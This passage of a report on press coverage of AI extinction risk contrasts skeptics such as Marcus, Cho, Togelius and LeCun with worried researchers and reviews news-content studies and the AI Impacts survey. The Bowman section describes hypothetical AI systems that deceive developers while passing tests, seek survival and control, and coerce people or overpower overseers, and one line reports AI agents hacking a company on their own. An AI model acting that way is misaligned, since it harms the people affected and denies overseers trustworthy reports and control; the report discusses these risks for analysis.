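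This is a reasonable objection to a confident prediction of extinction, because killing everyone is much harder than killing a great many people. It is a weaker objection to the fear that people will permanently lose control. Anyone who expects machines to outwit people also can't say in advance exactly how they would do it. Hinton's estimate covers the coming decades, so he could accept what Marcus says about 2030 without changing that estimate.

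Marcus also blames the people he calls "Doomers" for making the leading AI companies richer. He thinks investors put in billions more each time someone warns that AI will kill everyone. LeCun took nearly the opposite view three weeks later, telling Forlini that such talk from Amodei and Altman was bad for the industry and "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Neither offered figures, and the effect on investment has no bearing on whether the warnings are true.

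Journalists that autumn described Marcus both as a skeptic of AI and as someone warning of its dangers. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* called him a "critic/skeptic of AI". On October 5, less than four weeks after Marcus's reply to Cooper, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reported the "NYU Professor Emeritus" as warning that AI would lead to deaths and that self-regulation and the White House's safety frameworks were not enough. Both descriptions are accurate, since he doubts the technology and fears its consequences, but the word "skeptic" conveys only the doubt.

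### Kyunghyun Cho

Cho, an associate professor whom Bengio once supervised, did foundational work on translating languages with neural networks, which helped lead to the design behind ChatGPT. VentureBeat interviewed Cho shortly after the May 2023 statement appeared and introduced him as a prominent researcher who thought the warnings from Hinton and Bengio were distracting people from "the real issues".

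Cho complained that the discussion of extinction was "sucking the air out of the room", and gave the Senate hearing as his example. He had read the whole transcript and found no proposal for dealing with the harm AI was already doing or for making use of its benefits. When Senator Lindsey Graham raised the military use of AI, Altman had no suggestion for regulating it. Nobody discussed how AI could make health care fairer. Cho overstated the lack of proposals a little, since Marcus had asked for a regulatory agency at that hearing. Cho also offered no evidence that senators would have spent the time on health care if nobody had mentioned extinction.

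Cho listed rogue AI with nuclear weapons and climate change and said that "of course they can be dangerous". He thought it would be ridiculous to write a letter claiming there was "absolutely no way" a rogue AI could destroy humanity. Someone could share Hinton's estimate of the risk and still agree with Cho that the senators had wasted a hearing.

VentureBeat then asked Cho about Hinton and Bengio. He said he had "immense respect" for both men and for LeCun, and had studied under and worked with them. He objected to the constant emphasis on Hinton and Bengio, especially in the media, which he called "a kind of heroism in science". He said no scientist has ever stayed in a laboratory for 20 years and come out with AGI, and that progress in machine learning has always been the work of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands, worldwide and across decades. He thought there was a reason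 the organizers of open letters always put Hinton and Bengio at the top.

Cho admitted that when other people complained about stories of hero scientists, he used to think, "it's a fun story. Why not?" He changed his mind after seeing the effects of combining hero worship with predictions of doom. He said the famous researchers were "all just individuals" who could have different ideas, and he considered dissent a normal part of science.

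Cho had a further reason for not deferring to them. To say how worried people should be about AI, a scientist has to assign probabilities to possible futures and decide how good or bad each would be. Cho said that both judgments are partly subjective, unlike results in the hard sciences. Two experts who know the same facts about neural networks can therefore disagree without either making a technical mistake. The same reasoning counts against treating LeCun's reassurance as authoritative, although VentureBeat asked only about the other two. Technical knowledge is still relevant, because parts of the argument depend on technical questions, such as whether engineers can inspect what a system is doing.

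When VentureBeat asked Cho what he would tell other researchers about the risk, he said that he generally doesn't tell people, because he is "just one individual" and "My authority is not well-calibrated". He meant that nobody, including him, knows how far to trust his predictions. VentureBeat still used him to balance the views of prominent researchers, and so treated him as the kind of authority he had declined to be. He has also generally refused to sign petitions, so we can't infer what he thinks about extinction from the fact that he didn't sign the May statement.

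He was less careful when he agreed with Sara Hooker of Cohere for AI, a research group, that the people promoting fears about extinction were loud but "a fringe group" in both society and machine learning. He gave no numbers to support this claim about how many researchers hold that opinion.

### Julian Togelius

On April 4, 2023, before Hinton's resignation and the May statement, Togelius (2023), in *Thread by Julian Togelius*, asked whether the video game *Elden Ring* was an existential risk to humanity. He answered that it was a great game and that the idea of it killing everyone was ridiculous. Then he asked why anybody would take the same idea seriously about AI. The technology site BGR covered his thread and the accompanying blog post in a news story, *AI Researcher Says AI Threat To Humanity's Existence Is 'Ridiculous'*.

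Togelius answered the obvious objection that *Elden Ring* is not AI by saying that "AI" is only a name for a field of researchers and the algorithms, papers and software they produce, and that the name has stuck partly because "it's good PR". Software does not become dangerous because of what people call it. He answered the possible objection that a game cannot modify itself or spread across the internet by saying that no existing AI could either, while computer viruses had done so for decades. He also thought people put too much weight on intelligence, since making something more intelligent does not necessarily make it able to rule the world.

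The comparison with *Elden Ring* works against anyone who is frightened by the word "AI", but it doesn't answer Bengio's argument about subgoals. The claim about existing systems was also bound to become outdated. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked another company on their own. That is not the same as copying themselves across the internet, but it is something the game has never done.

Togelius was far more dismissive than Marcus or Cho. BGR called him an "AI researcher" without mentioning that he taught at NYU, so its readers could not have connected him with the others. The only opposing view it included came from an unnamed pioneer who saw a slight chance of disaster, and it then told readers that what to believe was up to them. NYU's *Game changers in video gaming* quotes a later comment by Togelius on game design, in which he said that generative AI is "neither the panacea nor the apocalypse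 that the hype suggests". He was talking about accuracy, because one broken level can ruin a whole game. The remark expresses skepticism about AI's capabilities and has little to do with extinction.

### LeCun the professor and LeCun the company scientist

LeCun has taught at NYU since 2003 and joined Facebook, now Meta, in December 2013, according to Fortune (2025). For about twelve years, reporters could correctly call him either a professor or a company scientist. Taylor introduced him in June 2023 as Meta's chief AI scientist and added further down that he was "also a professor at NYU". Digital Trends called him "Professor LeCun" in a story about the same event, but noted that he worked for Meta. TIME gave both jobs in one sentence. In 2024, TechSpot first called him a "Meta senior researcher", then called him "The New York University professor" a few paragraphs later, when reporting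 his criticism of language models.

He sounds more independent to readers when he is called a professor, with no apparent commercial interest, than when he is called a company scientist, who seems to be defending an employer. Which label is more useful depends on what he is talking about.

LeCun said at Meta's event in Paris that it would be a mistake to keep AI research "under lock and key". Readers needed to know that he worked for Meta, which had a commercial interest in the question. But identifying him with Meta would have led readers to expect the opposite opinion when he said that language models were a dead end. Now that he has founded AMI Labs, a story that identifies him only as an NYU professor leaves out his financial stake in his criticism of language models.

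LeCun presents himself as independent. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* takes its title from an interview he gave the *Financial Times* as he left Meta, in which he admitted that the company had published misleading test results for its Llama 4 model. This is some evidence that he wasn't just speaking for Meta, though it is easier to be candid about an employer when leaving. Not everyone at Meta shared his opinion of the danger. The Center for AI Safety lists Felix Juefei Xu, a research scientist at Meta AI, among those who signed the statement on extinction.

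### A worried group at the same university

While reporters were quoting NYU's skeptics, Samuel Bowman, an NYU associate professor of data science, linguistics and computer science, was leading a group that worked on AI risk. He ran the NYU Alignment Research Group from 2022 to 2024, and about a dozen researchers joined at the start. The AFP, VentureBeat and BGR stories do not mention the group.

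Bowman explained his worry in the group's founding post on NYU's website. Language models, he wrote, were improving quickly and largely by accident. GPT-3, for instance, could learn a task from a few examples, although nobody had designed it to do that. He thought academics often understated the progress. Serious researchers still claimed that language models could not handle negation, which he said ten minutes with a current model would disprove. He found it plausible that another decade or so of progress at the same rate would produce human-like behavior in most language use, reasoning and planning.

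He feared deliberate misuse. A government could assign the equivalent of one censor or intelligence officer to every citizen, which could create a new kind of stable totalitarian state. He also feared machines that pursue goals in ways their owners cannot oversee, and like Bengio he expected them to seek survival and control along the way. He gave the example of a system whose goal is to make a product as profitable as possible, which would benefit from coercing customers and overpowering the regulators and managers who might stop it.

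Bowman expected this problem to be hard to detect in advance. Developers might train a model to be truthful and find that it passes every test. A model that knows little about its situation has probably learned to try to tell the truth. One that knows who its developers are could instead have learned to say what they believe, true or not, and the two models would give the same answers whenever the developers are right. He said that models at the time lacked that kind of awareness, which was reassuring but also made the danger difficult to study.

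He concluded that the risk requires only that systems be competent enough and that people be unable to check their reasoning reliably. The world could respond by stopping the research everywhere or by building powerful systems responsibly, and he preferred the second. That would take reliable alignment methods, their use by everyone able to build such systems, and democratic control over the people who operate them. He called the details "debatable" and noted that not everyone in the group would endorse all of it.

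Bowman gave a milder reason in a statement for the Future of Life Institute. He thought organizations would keep putting AI into higher-stakes settings without conclusive evidence that it was reliable, "leading to potentially catastrophic accidents". Bowman and Marcus disagree about how capable language models are, but both worry about people relying on systems they cannot control.

Bowman's independence is open to question, as LeCun's is. He was on sabbatical at Anthropic when he founded the group, and some of its money came from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk. He now works on safety at Anthropic and is on long-term leave from NYU. A reporter who quoted him only as an NYU professor would leave out an employer, as some reporters did with LeCun.

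At least eight people who gave NYU as their affiliation signed the statement on extinction, including the philosopher David Chalmers and four people the center classed as AI scientists: Bowman, He He, Mengye Ren and Tim Rudner. Signatures are a poor measure of opinion, as Marcus and Cho both illustrate, but a reporter looking for an NYU computer scientist who endorsed the warning could have found one. Researchers at NYU also surveyed people who work on language and AI, and their survey is a better guide to opinion in the field than any of these professors.

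The groups even shared an institution. Bowman's group worked closely with NYU's Center for Data Science, and LeCun was the center's founding director from 2011 to 2014, according to Dartmouth's biography of him.

### Skeptics at Bengio's institute

Mila, the institute Bengio founded, has the opposite reputation, but opinions there are similarly mixed. After the May 2023 statement, Richards and two other Mila researchers joined Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, in writing *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* for the magazine *Noema*. They argued that extinction by a rogue AI should not be a global priority. They accepted that AI could contribute to the deaths of millions, for example if a military connected it to nuclear weapons, but thought such disasters were more likely to come from flawed systems than from superintelligent ones.

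They began their essay by disputing the common assumption that an intelligent species naturally wipes out a less intelligent one. Plants, for example, helped cause a mass extinction in the Late Devonian by changing the atmosphere, and many of the species that died out were probably more intelligent than plants. One species usually drives another to extinction by competing for resources, by hunting it or by altering its environment. On resources, they argued that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligence would want to keep them alive. This would change only if machines ran the whole economy, from mines to chip factories, and people could intervene at each step toward that.

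The argument about dependence is a good answer to anyone who expects a machine to destroy humanity the day after it becomes superintelligent. It is less reassuring over a longer period, because companies have strong reasons to automate as much of the economy as they can, and a checkpoint only helps if people are willing to stop there. Richards and colleagues also considered a machine that manipulates people into doing its work. They recommended teaching the public about AI and building tools against manipulation, much as companies train employees to recognize fraudulent emails. These measures might not be enough against something far more intelligent than a human fraudster.

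They compared the case for acting on extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad, however unlikely it is. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so it outweighs everything else. This is a fair criticism of people who say that even the tiniest chance of extinction must come first. Hinton does not need that argument, because his estimate is at least 10%. The professors mainly disagree with him about the probability, which they call extremely low without giving a figure.

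Like Cho, they thought attention was limited. They gave an example of what could go wrong: restricting the open release of models might hinder a rogue AI but would also make it harder to prevent monopolies and promote transparency. They still wanted some research on existential risk to continue, including work on detecting manipulative behavior in AI systems. LeCun's verdict is much harsher than theirs.

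The essay also suggests that most researchers in the field would refuse to stop all AI research or to regulate it like nuclear weapons, and that they must therefore consider extinction a distant prospect. But a researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still oppose both measures, perhaps because they doubt a ban would work. Valérie Pisano, Mila's chief executive, and Timothy O'Donnell, another researcher there, had joined Bengio in signing the statement on extinction. Mila and NYU both had people on each side, so a scientist's opinion couldn't be reliably inferred from their institution.

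### Was NYU unusually prominent?

No one appears to have counted skeptical quotations by university. These stories give examples of NYU professors taking the skeptical side, but they don't show how often that happens. Measuring it would require a large sample of articles, a record of each quoted expert's university and opinion, and a comparison with the number of AI researchers at each university.

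Anyone counting these experts would also have to decide how to classify them. LeCun could be listed under NYU, Meta or AMI Labs. Marcus could count as a skeptic based on his AFP interview, or as someone warning about AI based on his Fox Business appearance. BGR's readers would not have known that Togelius was at NYU. If LeCun were counted as a company scientist and Marcus as someone warning about AI, the only NYU skeptics left would be Togelius and Cho, and Cho refused to estimate the risk.

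If NYU professors were quoted more often than their numbers would predict, we can only guess why. LeCun's professorship may have led reporters to think of the university when they wanted a skeptic. Its professors may also have been unusually easy to find. Togelius's story began with a thread and a blog post, VentureBeat opened its interview with Cho by asking about his tweets on the Senate hearing, and Marcus publishes a newsletter.

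There is little evidence that being in New York, near many newsrooms, also helped, though it might have. AFP interviewed Marcus in San Francisco, and LeCun made his most quoted remark in Paris. Forlini did meet LeCun in New York, at a café around the corner from his company.

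## Whose voices do counts of news articles find?

Researchers in several countries have counted the people who appear in AI news, though they weren't studying the disagreement among the Turing Award winners. Their conclusions seem to conflict. Some found that newspapers deferred to the technology industry and others found them cautious, while critics of the press complain that it publishes too many predictions of doom. Much of the conflict arises because the teams read different newspapers from different periods and counted different things.

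### How a content analysis works

The researchers choose outlets and dates, collect the articles that match a search term, and discard those that mention the subject only in passing. They write a codebook, a set of rules for classifying what each article contains. The rules specify, for example, whether a professor who also works for a company counts as a scientist or a business source. Several people then separately classify some of the same articles, and the researchers check how often their classifications match.

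Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, searched one quality paper and one tabloid each from Switzerland, Germany, the UK and the US, and found 2,594 articles from November 2020 to November 2022. Eleven trained coders dropped those with no interpretation of AI, leaving 1,588. For each interpretation, the coders recorded who offered it. Their agreement on the speaker scored 0.72, on a scale where 0 is the level expected from guessing and 1 is perfect. With eight types of speaker to choose from, that means they picked the same type about three times in four.

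The journalists who wrote the articles supplied 62.6% of the interpretations. People from business supplied 13.4%, scientists 11.5%, experts who were not scientists 6.3% and politicians 3.2%. The coders disagreed often enough that the small gap between business people and scientists doesn't mean much.

Zai and colleagues then used software to look for speakers in the same papers and got a very different ranking, with politicians first at 32.8% and journalists down to 14.6%. Counts of names are a poor substitute for counts of opinions. The software counted named people who were the subject of a sentence, so it would count a president who signed a bill without giving an opinion about AI. It also missed most of the journalists, who rarely name themselves in their own articles.

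Even a perfect count can't show on its own whether coverage is balanced, because that depends on what scientists in general think. A count by profession shows even less, because it puts Hinton and LeCun in the same category. A newspaper that quoted only Hinton could have the same share of scientists among its sources as one that quoted both men equally.

### The same few scientists

The best evidence that reporters rely on a handful of scientists comes from Canada. In *Entraîner l'actualité*, Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues searched for names in 7,244 articles that *La Presse*, *Le Devoir*, the *Globe and Mail*, the *Toronto Star* and *Maclean's* published from 2012 to 2021. Bengio's name appeared 491 times in 344 articles and Hinton's 190 times in 117. The next most mentioned computer scientist was Joëlle Pineau of McGill University and Facebook, with 48 mentions in 30 articles. The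 most mentioned critic of AI was the physicist Stephen Hawking, with 71 mentions in 63 articles.

A scientist's share of the coverage depends heavily on which articles researchers count as being about AI. Bengio was much more prominent than other scientists in the 2012–2021 collection, but he appeared in 344 articles, less than 5% of the total. Dandurand and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found him in 93% of the articles about AI in *La Presse*. That study must have used a much narrower selection, because the 2012–2021 collection includes 2,295 articles from *La Presse*, and even if all 344 of Bengio's had appeared there, his share would be only 15%. The collection's broad search also brought in video game reviews and stories about a financial company called iA, whose name matches the French abbreviation for AI.

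The team also interviewed 14 journalists, who explained why they kept going back to the same people. One asked who could be better to talk about AI than the person who makes it. Another said that even a reporter who is very good at mathematics has trouble staying critical in front of someone like Bengio. These answers support Cho's complaint about hero scientists, although the reporters described a shortage of time and expertise more than hero worship.

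News coverage that relied on Bengio and Hinton in those years did not necessarily include warnings of extinction. In *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype*, Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023) complained that the two men, like Pineau, "advocate for the development and deployment of AI" in interviews and have a stake in its success. The article appeared on April 20, 2023, about two weeks before Hinton publicly broke with Google. By December 2025, people in Canadian technology were making the opposite complaint. The entrepreneur Nicole Janssen told The Logic, a business news site, that much of what Hinton and Bengio say is "very negative on AI".

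Reporters' favorite sources stayed the same, but what those sources said about AI changed. A high count of articles featuring Bengio would have been evidence of enthusiasm for AI in 2018 and of alarm in 2024. The Canadian figures are therefore good evidence of whom reporters call, but a poor guide to what readers have heard about AI risk since 2023.

### How much room industry gets

The New Protagonist Network, a project on the technology industry's influence over AI reporting, examined the *New York Times* from January through March 2024. In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) reports that 67% of the people quoted worked in commercial technology, as did 61% of the people mentioned, while civil society groups accounted for 3.5%. Barakat doesn't give the number of articles, so it is hard to tell how much a few long stories about one company could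 have affected the percentages.

Barakat also noticed that the paper called industry employees "AI experts" and a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, an "outside expert". It typically presented people from outside the industry as skeptics or contrarians, whatever they had said. Readers could easily have concluded that knowledge of AI came from the companies and that everyone else was just objecting.

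However, a large share for industry doesn't mean a large share for people who dismiss catastrophic risk. LeCun, who worked for Meta in early 2024, would have counted as industry, but so would the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had all signed the statement on extinction. Hinton had left Google and would have been among the outsiders. The 67% could include many people who were worried about extinction, or hardly any.

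Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, looked more closely at how an article's sources relate to its tone. They coded 208 articles about AI published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. About three-quarters cited someone from a company, and only eight cited an activist.

They also recorded whether the people cited had a stake in the AI product under discussion, and counted university researchers who were developing it as having one. Of the 52 articles that cited only people with a stake, 71% emphasized benefits more than costs. Of the 41 that cited nobody with a stake, 12% did. The sources may not have caused all of this difference. A reporter covering a new medical tool will naturally call its developers, and one covering a wrongful arrest will call other people, so the topic could determine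 both the sources and the tone. About a fifth of the articles that cited only people with a stake still emphasized costs more than benefits, because the journalists added their own criticism.

The study shows that a university post does not make a source independent. It is less useful for judging the laureates, who mostly talk to reporters about the future of the field rather than a product they are developing. LeCun is the exception because he founded AMI Labs.

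The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* draws much the same conclusion from the research as a whole. Industry sources tend to lead the coverage, and reporters often accept claims about what the technology can do without questioning them. The article adds that there is "plenty of sensationalist coverage" of killer robots and existential risk.

### How much of the news is about extinction

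In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) measured how often existential risk appears beside other dangers. They collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to find the 16,312 that reported a negative effect of AI and to sort the effects into categories, and an article could fall into several.

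| Type of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as overreliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as sexual images of children | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The 7.2% is a share of the articles that report harm. Existential risk appears in less than 3% of all the AI articles the team collected. The category is also broader than existential risk strictly defined, because it includes a loss of control over AI that leads to war or the use of nuclear weapons, which people might survive.

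GPT-4o's sorting was fairly rough. Two of the researchers agreed almost perfectly when they classified 1,060 of the effects by hand, but GPT-4o scored only 0.60 against their labels on a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. The team kept only the six categories in which GPT-4o caught at least 70% of the cases the researchers had found. The method is therefore too imprecise to support a figure as exact as 7.24%, but existential risk would remain far behind the societal and legal categories even if its true share were twice as high.

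Existential risk came up at modestly different rates by region and politics. It appeared in 9% of the articles from Europe and the Middle East and was least common in Africa. Right-leaning outlets mentioned it in 9.1% of their articles and left-leaning ones in 6.8%.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a second study by the same three researchers, sorted 12,385 articles from six countries into seven categories from a different list. One category, "AI system safety, failures, & limitations", appeared in 20% of the American articles, a much larger figure than the first study's. It is easy to misread because the category includes both human extinction and chatbots whose safeguards are easy to break. Within this category, left-leaning American outlets concentrated on systems that work badly, and right-leaning ones on the possibility of systems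 "annihilat[ing] humankind". The 20% therefore can't serve as an estimate of how often either fear appeared. The two studies also used the same news database and the same dates, so they don't independently confirm each other.

Studies of the big American papers also found that reporters mostly wrote about other things. Vicsek and colleagues found a threat to humanity's existence in only "a few articles" out of 208, and the terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" were almost absent from the coverage. Lee and Park (2026), in *Framing Generative AI*, found that the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* discussed the social and economic effects of generative AI, which produces text and images, more than its cultural and political effects.

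### Deference, caution or doom?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has for two decades studied how the press covers technology, argues by contrast in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* that the media were "flooded with doomsday scenarios" in 2023 and rarely told readers about the movements and donors promoting them. She cites a *TIME* cover that read "THE END OF HUMANITY" and an analysis of British headlines from early 2023, which found that only 13% were about positive uses of AI.

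The headline figure doesn't show that the other 87% were about doom, since a headline about students cheating with ChatGPT isn't positive either. The individual examples are real, but Weiss-Blatt chose them because they were alarming, so they can't show how common such stories were. She also cites a *Guardian* journalist who reported that an article on the worst that could happen with AI had drawn five times as many readers as its companion on the best. If the 7% of articles that mention existential risk each drew five times as many readers as each of the others, they would account for more than a quarter of all the reading. One pair of articles can't establish that ratio, but the calculation shows how a small part of the coverage could seem much larger to readers.

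João Magalhães and Rik Smit found that news coverage of AI fell between hype and panic, according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*. They studied the *New York Times*, *De Volkskrant* in the Netherlands and *Folha de S.Paulo* in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. All three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, and treated its arrival as unavoidable but its consequences as uncertain. Magalhães thinks that portraying AI as unavoidable served the big technology companies, and that journalists should have given more room to people calling for radical resistance.

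This helps explain how newspapers can look both alarmist and deferential. A story can compare AI to the atomic bomb while quoting only people who build AI. Barakat counted employers, Vicsek and colleagues judged tone, and Weiss-Blatt looked mostly at headlines, so all of them could be right about the same newspaper.

| Study | Outlets | Period and number of articles | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
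| Dandurand and colleagues | Five Canadian publications | 2012–2021; 7,244 | Bengio and Hinton far ahead of other scientists |
| Zai and colleagues | Eight papers in four countries | November 2020–November 2022; 1,588 | Business and science lead, after journalists themselves |
| Vicsek and colleagues | Three US papers | July 2021–June 2022; 208 | Cautious tone, rosier when only people with a stake speak |
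| University of Manchester | Papers in the US, the Netherlands and Brazil | June 2020–September 2023 | AI as unavoidable, with an uncertain outcome |
| Barakat | *New York Times* | January–March 2024 | Two-thirds of people quoted work in commercial technology |
| Allaham and colleagues | 157 outlets in 27 countries | January 2022–October 2024; 16,312 | Existential risk in 7% of articles on AI's harms |

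Much of the disagreement arises because the studies cover different periods. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, five months after the articles in Vicsek and colleagues' study ended and two weeks after those in Zai and colleagues' did. Neither study covers 2023, so neither is evidence against what Weiss-Blatt says about that year. The 27-country study includes 2023 but combines it with the eleven months before ChatGPT's release and most of 2024, which could hide a sharp peak in the spring of 2023.

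The choice of outlets also affects the results. In Vicsek and colleagues' sample, benefits outweighed costs in 58% of the *Wall Street Journal*'s articles but only 29% of the *Washington Post*'s. Overall, articles stressing benefits lead those stressing costs by 46% to 37%, largely because the *Journal* supplied nearly half the sample. If the three papers had equal weight, the lead would shrink to about 42% to 40%. In the 27-country study, the team could download only about a quarter of the articles it wanted. Paywalls blocked many of the rest, so the sample probably contains too little from newspapers that charge their readers.

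### The count that would settle it

None of these studies measured how often stories that quote Hinton or Bengio also quote LeCun. The Canadian figures do set an upper limit for the years before the quarrel. LeCun's name appeared in only 15 of the 7,244 articles, so at most 15 of the 344 articles that mentioned Bengio, or about 4%, could also have mentioned LeCun. Any claim about whether the pairing became common after June 2023 still rests on impressions, including those from the stories in this report.

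Researchers could start with all the articles about catastrophic or existential risk from AI that a fixed list of outlets published from January 2023 to November 2026. They should search by subject, because searching for the laureates Hinton, Bengio and LeCun by name would miss stories that mention none of them, such as most of the coverage of Jacob Coxon's resignation. A random sample of about 400 stories that quote Hinton or Bengio would be enough to estimate the share that also quote LeCun to within five percentage points.

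Two people should code each article by hand, since software would count a mention of LeCun as a quotation from him. They would record every person who gives an opinion, all of that person's employers, and how many words the person gets. They would record separately how likely the person thinks a catastrophe is and how soon the person expects human-level AI, so that someone who doubts AI's capabilities isn't counted as someone who doubts its risks. Marcus would be a good test case for the codebook.

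Researchers need a separate rule for counting news agency stories, because several outlets can run the same one. Courthouse News and Fortune both ran O'Brien's account of Hinton's 2023 talk, under different headlines. Counting it once would measure what reporters do, while counting every reprint would come closer to what readers saw. Researchers should also report results by year, because Amodei and other company figures had partly replaced the laureates by 2026.

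If most stories with Hinton or Bengio also included LeCun, the press would have a habit of pairing them. If only one in ten did, the "godfathers" stories would be memorable exceptions, and most readers would have seen the worried laureates' views without those of their best-known opponent. The coders should also note whether each story quotes any other AI researcher or cites a survey of them, because a story that does both gives readers some way to judge how typical the famous researchers' views are.

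## How likely do AI researchers think a catastrophe is?

Two teams have surveyed many AI researchers about catastrophe, and reporters have widely quoted the results of both. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed authors from across the field in October 2023. A team working through NYU surveyed specialists in language and AI in May and June 2022, before ChatGPT came out. In both surveys, many of the people who expected AI to do more good than harm also took the possibility of catastrophe seriously, so they would be hard to place on either side of a story about Hinton and LeCun.

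### The AI Impacts survey

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported answers from 2,778 people. AI Impacts tried to survey everyone who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. It found working email addresses for 18,459 of the roughly 21,800 people it identified, and 15% of those it reached responded. The invitation described the topic vaguely, to avoid attracting people with strong opinions about risk, and offered $50 or a donation to charity.

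The team asked about extreme outcomes in two ways. In the first, participants assumed that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", would exist at some point. They then divided 100% among its possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". At the end of the survey, each person answered one of three randomly assigned questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", in effect estimating p(doom).

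| Outcome | People answering | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effect, assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Extinction or disempowerment because people cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

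Asked about the long-run effects of AI, 37.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. Asked about human extinction or disempowerment, between 41.2% and 51.4% gave it at least a 10% chance, depending on how the question was worded.

Extinction caused by losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction caused by AI in any way, but the people asked about control gave higher probabilities. The same thing happened in the 2022 edition of the survey. Different people answered each question, so no individual contradicted themselves, but AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the groups should have had similar opinions. Naming a specific cause probably made a disaster easier to imagine. A reporter who wanted a median from this survey could truthfully have published either 5% or 10%.

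Between the summer 2022 and October 2023 surveys, the year by which the combined forecast gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047. Researchers were not noticeably more worried in the second survey, although Hinton's resignation, the two public statements and the Munk debate had all taken place since the first. The mean probability of extinction or disempowerment from AI advances went from 15.7% to 16.2%, a trivial change given that only 149 people answered that question in 2022. The mean probability of an extremely bad long-run effect fell from 14% to 9%.

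### What a median of 5% means

Suppose seven researchers estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%. These answers are invented to resemble the real ones. The median is the middle answer, 5%, and four of the seven researchers answered 5% or more. The mean is 14%, because the 60% answer pulls it up. If that answer were 95%, the mean would rise to 19% and the median would stay at 5%. Three of the seven, or 43%, gave at least a 10% chance.

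The median of 5% is the middle estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome, not the share of researchers who are worried. Reading it as a share would make Hinton and Bengio seem almost alone, but at least 37.8% of respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave a figure as high as the bottom of Hinton's range. In total, 57.8% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, while the other 42.2%, like LeCun, gave it a lower one. The median doesn't show whether a person who answers 5% should be counted as worried.

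Researchers' estimates varied widely, though headlines could suggest that they agreed on 5%. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines in early January 2024 were all variations on the claim that researchers think there is a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. That is acceptable shorthand for the median, but it leaves out the spread. On the question about extinction or disempowerment from AI advances, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points. One in ten respondents gave an extremely bad long-run effect at least a 25% chance. The headlines also dropped "disempowerment", so readers would have assumed every respondent was picturing extinction.

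The magazine explained the median correctly in the article, writing that half of the respondents had put the probability at 5% or more, but its headline is harder to defend. The critics the magazine interviewed gave reasons to suspect that the survey exaggerated the risk, but no evidence of by how much.

### Did the questions lead people to doom?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 people AI Impacts invited to take its survey, but he declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of the questions came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to having to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion.

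His objection is fair for the question about long-run effects. Someone who thinks such machines will never exist, but would probably be disastrous if they did, would have to give a high number. However, the questions about extinction or disempowerment don't require respondents to assume that such machines will exist. They are about "future AI advances" or "future advanced AI systems", and a person who expected little from either could answer 0%. If the assumption had inflated the results, the question that included it should have produced the highest numbers, but it produced the lowest mean and the smallest share of people giving at least 10%.

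Many respondents also gave reassuring answers, so if the questions were designed to persuade people that AI is dangerous, they weren't very effective. 68.3% thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, though 48% of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Most of those asked about public concern over future AI risks thought it came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

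Dietterich's broader complaint is that most respondents were not "performing a careful risk analysis". Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, did take part but later regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Both are right that the answers are quick guesses. Leaving out the mechanism has an advantage, though, because listing particular mechanisms would probably have raised the estimates, as seems to have happened with the question about control.

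The survey contains strong evidence that researchers' guesses are unstable. AI Impacts asked some respondents for the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing, and asked others how likely it was to exist by given dates. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied 34 years. When AI Impacts asked about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, which should be nearly the same thing, the date for a 50% chance moved from 2047 to 2116.

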